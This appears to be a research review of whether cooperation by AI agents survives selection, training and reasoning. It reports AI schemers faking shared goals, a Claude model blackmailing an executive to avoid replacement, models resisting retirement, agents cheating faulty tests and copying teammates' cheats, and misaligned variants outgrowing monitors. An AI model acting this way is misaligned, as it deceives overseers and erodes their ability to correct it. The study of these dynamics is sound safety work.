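Other programs look for a mathematical proof that their partner will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. A proof of it would make them cooperate, which meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists and they cooperate.

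Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the robust program and three proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, provided one of the four has a suitable setting. Agents from different developers would therefore not need identical code, or even the same method of checking each other, to cooperate. The exact-match program cooperates with none of the four.

#### What the programs must be able to check

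Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs about large neural networks may be impossible to find. Running the other program is more practical, but it becomes difficult with more than two players. In a group of three, each run of Oesterheld's program would start 2 − 2ε further runs on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they all stop. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that run each other can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's could.

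Each agent must also be sure that the code it reads is the code that will make the decision. A language model's choice depends on its prompt and tools as well as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so an agent that ran its partner's model with a slightly different prompt could mispredict its choice. The partner must be unable to tell a trial run from the real decision, or it could cooperate only in trials.

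Growth makes checking even harder. An AI might today show people code that contains the promise, then replace it next year or build a successor without the promise. To rely on the code, people would need to control later changes to it, which is a form of the power they expect to lose. People also can't offer their own code in return, so sharing code works much better between AIs than between AIs and people.

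Evidence that a partner tends to make similar decisions is weaker, and may be easy to fake. In further experiments that Tewolde describes, language models cooperated more when told they had such a partner. It made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was random.

### Promises between people and AI systems

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers promises that people make to AIs, whereas the promises discussed so far were made by AIs. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing its own. An early schemer may be too weak to be confident of seizing power, and it may expect developers to replace it with a model that has different goals. In that case the AI is the party whose position is getting worse, and it might agree to reveal its goals or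 do honest safety research in exchange for a later payment.

Suppose the AI thinks that rebelling has a 10 per cent chance of getting it something worth 100, and that failure would get it nothing. Rebelling is then worth 10 to it. If developers offer a payment worth 20, it should accept only if it thinks they are at least 50 per cent likely to pay. By the time the payment is due, the developers may have no further use for the AI.

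The AI has good reason to be suspicious of a developer's offer. Developers control nearly everything it sees and often test models with invented situations, so a generous offer could be another test. The AI also can't sue them for breaking a promise, unless the law changes as Salib and Goldstein propose. Developers could place the promised money with an independent trustee with a legal duty to spend it as agreed. That would protect the AI if the company changed its mind, but the AI would still have to believe that the trustee existed.

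Developers also have trouble checking a model's claims, since a model without secret goals might claim to have some in order to collect the reward. Rewarding results they can test, such as finding a real flaw in their security, is safer than rewarding a confession.

Anthropic made a simpler promise in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers later models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, though it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Models may have less reason to resist retirement if they are told it doesn't mean deletion.

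Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models is unusual because it matters only after a model has stopped being useful. The model also doesn't have to do anything in return. Anthropic still has selfish reasons to keep its word. Storing the weights costs little compared with training a model, and breaking the promise could make later models and the public trust the company less. But retired models can't check that their weights still exist or complain if they don't, so enforcement depends on the company itself and on outsiders who might find out if it broke the promise. If the company closed, the promise would end, and whoever acquired the weights would decide whether to keep them.

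## Do training and selection preserve cooperative behaviour?

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but by the time a model is retired, a newer one is doing its work. Developers keep retraining AI systems, copying the ones that perform well and dropping the rest. An agent that cooperates with people for no gain could therefore be replaced by a less generous one, even if it always kept its word. Further training could also gradually remove the behaviour from a single system.

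### When less cooperative variants spread

Mohseni models the first danger with two kinds of AI. Aligned variants leave a share x_a of their resources to people, while misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch each misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of what it holds. Both kinds grow in proportion to what they keep.

1. An aligned variant keeps 1 − x_a.
2. A misaligned variant keeps 1 − σq on average.
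3. The misaligned variant grows faster when 1 − σq > 1 − x_a, which simplifies to

**σq < x_a.**

Suppose aligned variants give away 0.2 of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 0.8 of theirs. The expected sanction is 0.4, so a misaligned variant keeps 0.6 on average while an aligned one keeps 0.8, and the misaligned variant dies out. If monitors caught only a fifth of them, the expected sanction would be 0.16, and a misaligned variant would keep 0.84 and eventually take over, however rare it was at first. More generous populations are harder to protect, because doubling the amount aligned variants give away (x_a) doubles the sanction needed.

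The monitors may themselves be AI systems. If misaligned monitors never report anyone, detection gets worse as they spread. Let z be the misaligned share of the population and q₀ the detection rate when every monitor is aligned, so that q = q₀(1 − z). The two kinds grow equally fast when σq₀(1 − z) = x_a, which gives a tipping point of

**z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀) = 1 − 0.2/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5.**

| Misaligned share | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | Misaligned variants |
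|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.36 | Shrink |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.24 | Shrink |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | Hold steady |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.16 | Grow |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 | Grow |

The tipping point depends heavily on how good the monitors are. It drops to 17 per cent if q₀ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and to zero if q₀ falls to 0.25. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. With outside monitors who always catch half, misaligned variants would die out even if they started at 90 per cent.

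Mohseni also simulated selection along the illustrative path on which AI becomes steadily more capable and independent. At the start, 80 per cent of the AI population has a care parameter (α) of 0.99 or more, and 1 per cent doesn't care about people at all. If that mix never changes, people's average welfare falls below its pre-AI level three quarters of the way along the path. With fast selection, welfare falls below that level less than a third of the way along. Part of the reason is that detection gets worse in this simulation as AI becomes more capable.

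A few very caring AIs can't make up for others that care too little. When one AI gives to people, every AI that cares about them benefits, so those that care less leave the giving to those that care more. The givers then grow more slowly and control a shrinking share of resources. Mohseni proves that a single AI with resources and too little care is enough to bring people's share to or below x_h, the share that restores their old welfare.

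All of this assumes that variants that keep more resources spread faster. At present, an AI model spreads because a company runs more copies of it and customers pay for them. Mohseni counts a lost customer or a decision to retire an AI model as a sanction, so Mohseni's model can also describe today's market, but it leaves open how large those sanctions are.

### Developers as breeders

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* treats nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection, even where people do the choosing, because it holds that competition dictates their choices. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, object that this ignores who controls reproduction. Dogs meet the conditions for natural selection, since they vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by not breeding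 the aggressive ones. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy and which to discard, rather than leaving them to compete in the wild.

In Mohseni's terms, a developer who retires a misaligned model and all its copies sets σ close to 1. If x_a is 0.2, the developer then needs to catch only a little over a fifth of misaligned models. This is a strong reply as long as people do the selecting and can see what they are selecting.

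Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI may not be safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might similarly want lethal AI. They also agree that AIs which copied themselves without supervision, or "went feral", would be dangerous.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They argue that many parties already select among freely downloadable models, and that some of them want evasion or offensive capability. They add that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which made them no harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence.

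Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that thousands of independent breeders are still breeders, and that chess computers became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The first reply is fair, but selection by breeders does little to protect people from a harmful trait that the breeders profit from. The second is weaker because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. It therefore could not behave well just to pass a test, as a more aware system might.

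Developers can select only on behaviour they notice, and there are signs that this is getting harder to do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In response, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those methods lag behind, q falls as the systems become more capable.

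### Learning agents and changing payoffs

Selection acts between systems, while reinforcement learning changes a single system according to the rewards it receives. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early demonstration of this in 2017, using two games. In the first, two agents gathered apples in a shared field, and each could fire a beam that knocked the other out of the game for a while. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to shoot more often when apples were scarce. In the second, two agents played wolves hunting prey, and they hunted together more when the game gave a larger reward for it. Agents with larger neural networks shot more in the first game and cooperated more in the second, so extra capacity strengthened whichever behaviour was rewarded.

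A simple learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, so in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting slightly more often always looks better to it. Two such learners therefore tend to drift into mutual defection. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a method called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns next. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat in the repeated game.

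A simplified calculation shows how this depends on the payoffs. Suppose two agents almost always cooperate, and one considers cooperating less often by a small amount d. It gains (T − R)d by exploiting its partner. If the partner learns to cooperate less often by kd in response, the agent loses k(R − S)d. Cooperating as before is therefore better when

**k > (T − R)/(R − S).**

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, k has to be above two thirds. If the reward for mutual cooperation falls to 2.4, k has to be above 1.08, so the partner must cut its cooperation by more than the agent did. If the reward falls to 1.2, the partner must cut its cooperation by more than three times as much as the agent did. If the partner has stopped learning, k is zero, and looking ahead in this way gives the agent no reason to cooperate. Contracts like those of Haupt and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the payoffs.

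The most direct test of whether cooperation lasts would be to train agents until they cooperate, then remove the benefit and keep training them. Such experiments appear to be rare. Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained under different payoffs, which shows what agents learn in each case but not how quickly they stop cooperating once it has become a habit. Tewolde and colleagues came fairly close in their comparison of cooperation devices. Their simulated selection eliminated GPT-4o, which sometimes cooperated, when no device made cooperation advantageous. But the selection changed only how common each model was, not the models themselves.

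Language models can also become less cooperative without further training, because their behaviour depends on what is in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one game, when the models did not write out their reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated about 100 per cent of the time however many rounds it saw. GPT-OSS-20B's results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a model that cooperates at the start of a relationship may not cooperate after many rounds.

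### Reasoning and cooperation

Developers have trained recent models to reason at length before answering, mainly to make them better at problems in mathematics and programming. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested what this does to cooperation. They compared models from four companies with versions that reason, using 100 trials for each game. These are the shares of trials in which each model cooperated in a single round:

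| Model, then its reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

In this public goods game, a contributor got back only half of what it put in, so the reasoning models may have worked out that a selfish player should keep its money. Prompting GPT-4o to think in 15 steps similarly cut its cooperation from 96 to 33 per cent. GPT-4o wrote those steps itself, and in one published example the last step included ensuring self-interest, which would push the answer towards defection.

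The models then played ten rounds in groups of four. Groups made up only of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 agents earned 740. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate settled below 50 per cent, although GPT-4o had started at 95 per cent. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. A developer who compared agents only within a group would therefore pick o1, the free rider, and lower the earnings of later groups. However, the models weren't told that the game would repeat, so o1 had little reason to build a reputation.

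In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) did show their agents the history. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people in a similar experiment. None of the four models without extended reasoning gave five tokens or fewer in any round, while the reasoning model o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time.

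Reasoning didn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to medium effort, never gave so little and always joined the group with sanctions, though it contributed only 11 tokens on average. Reasoning barely changed Claude 3.7's behaviour. Turning reasoning off would not restore cooperation, since recent models defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games even without it.

Reasoning seems to make a model's cooperation depend more on what it gains. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, for example, the reasoning models helped only when others would hear about it. This is useful while cooperation benefits the model, but it suggests that cooperation may not last once the benefit ends, unless training has also given the model another reason to cooperate, as it may have done with Claude. Last-round behaviour changes a lot between model generations, so that reason may not carry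 over to the next generation.

### How one agent affects the rest

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, had language-model agents share a limited resource. Groups of cooperative agents lasted all 12 rounds without overusing it, but when the researchers introduced uncooperative behaviour, groups could collapse within one to seven rounds. Defences based on language models caught some kinds of bad behaviour and largely missed others.

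The researchers in that study made the agents behave badly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, asked whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an agent could report the fault instead. Cheating wronged whoever set the task, so the study is about rule-breaking among teammates rather than betrayal between them.

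Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone, but 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

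Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. In Mohseni's model, a sanction works by taking resources from the misaligned variant. Here cheating spread by example, and rejected cheats stayed in the record for other agents to see. Agents may have copied a cheat both because it was the only code they had seen pass and because acceptance looked like permission.

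Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12 per cent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

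The habit was less durable than one might expect from these figures. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the habit, though a developer who trained the next model on the accepted work might make it permanent.

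### How far alignment training carries over

If selection and imitation can both erode cooperation, developers need training that still works in situations they didn't foresee. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios like the one in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. They averaged the results of three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

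Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios very similar to the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, it fell to about 3 per cent. A set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, though it had one twenty-eighth as much text. Training on these conversations also led to better results on a broader audit, even though the AI in them faced no dilemma of its own.

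Training on cases close to the test also made the test a worse guide to behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it. A breeder who relied on the blackmail test would have thought the two models equally safe. In the invasion condition, this kind of training lowers q but leaves much of the misalignment in place.

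Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and in a related experiment the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used a different model and different documents, found that the effects tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI. The details of the documents and the later training evidently matter, but neither company has fully explained why.

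By December 2026, Lindsey was saying that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's company had published more hopeful results seven months earlier. An AI could learn to accept its own replacement gracefully in a fictional office scenario and still exploit a supplier it no longer needs.

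The later rewards also have to favour the behaviour the model was taught. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments encourage cheating.
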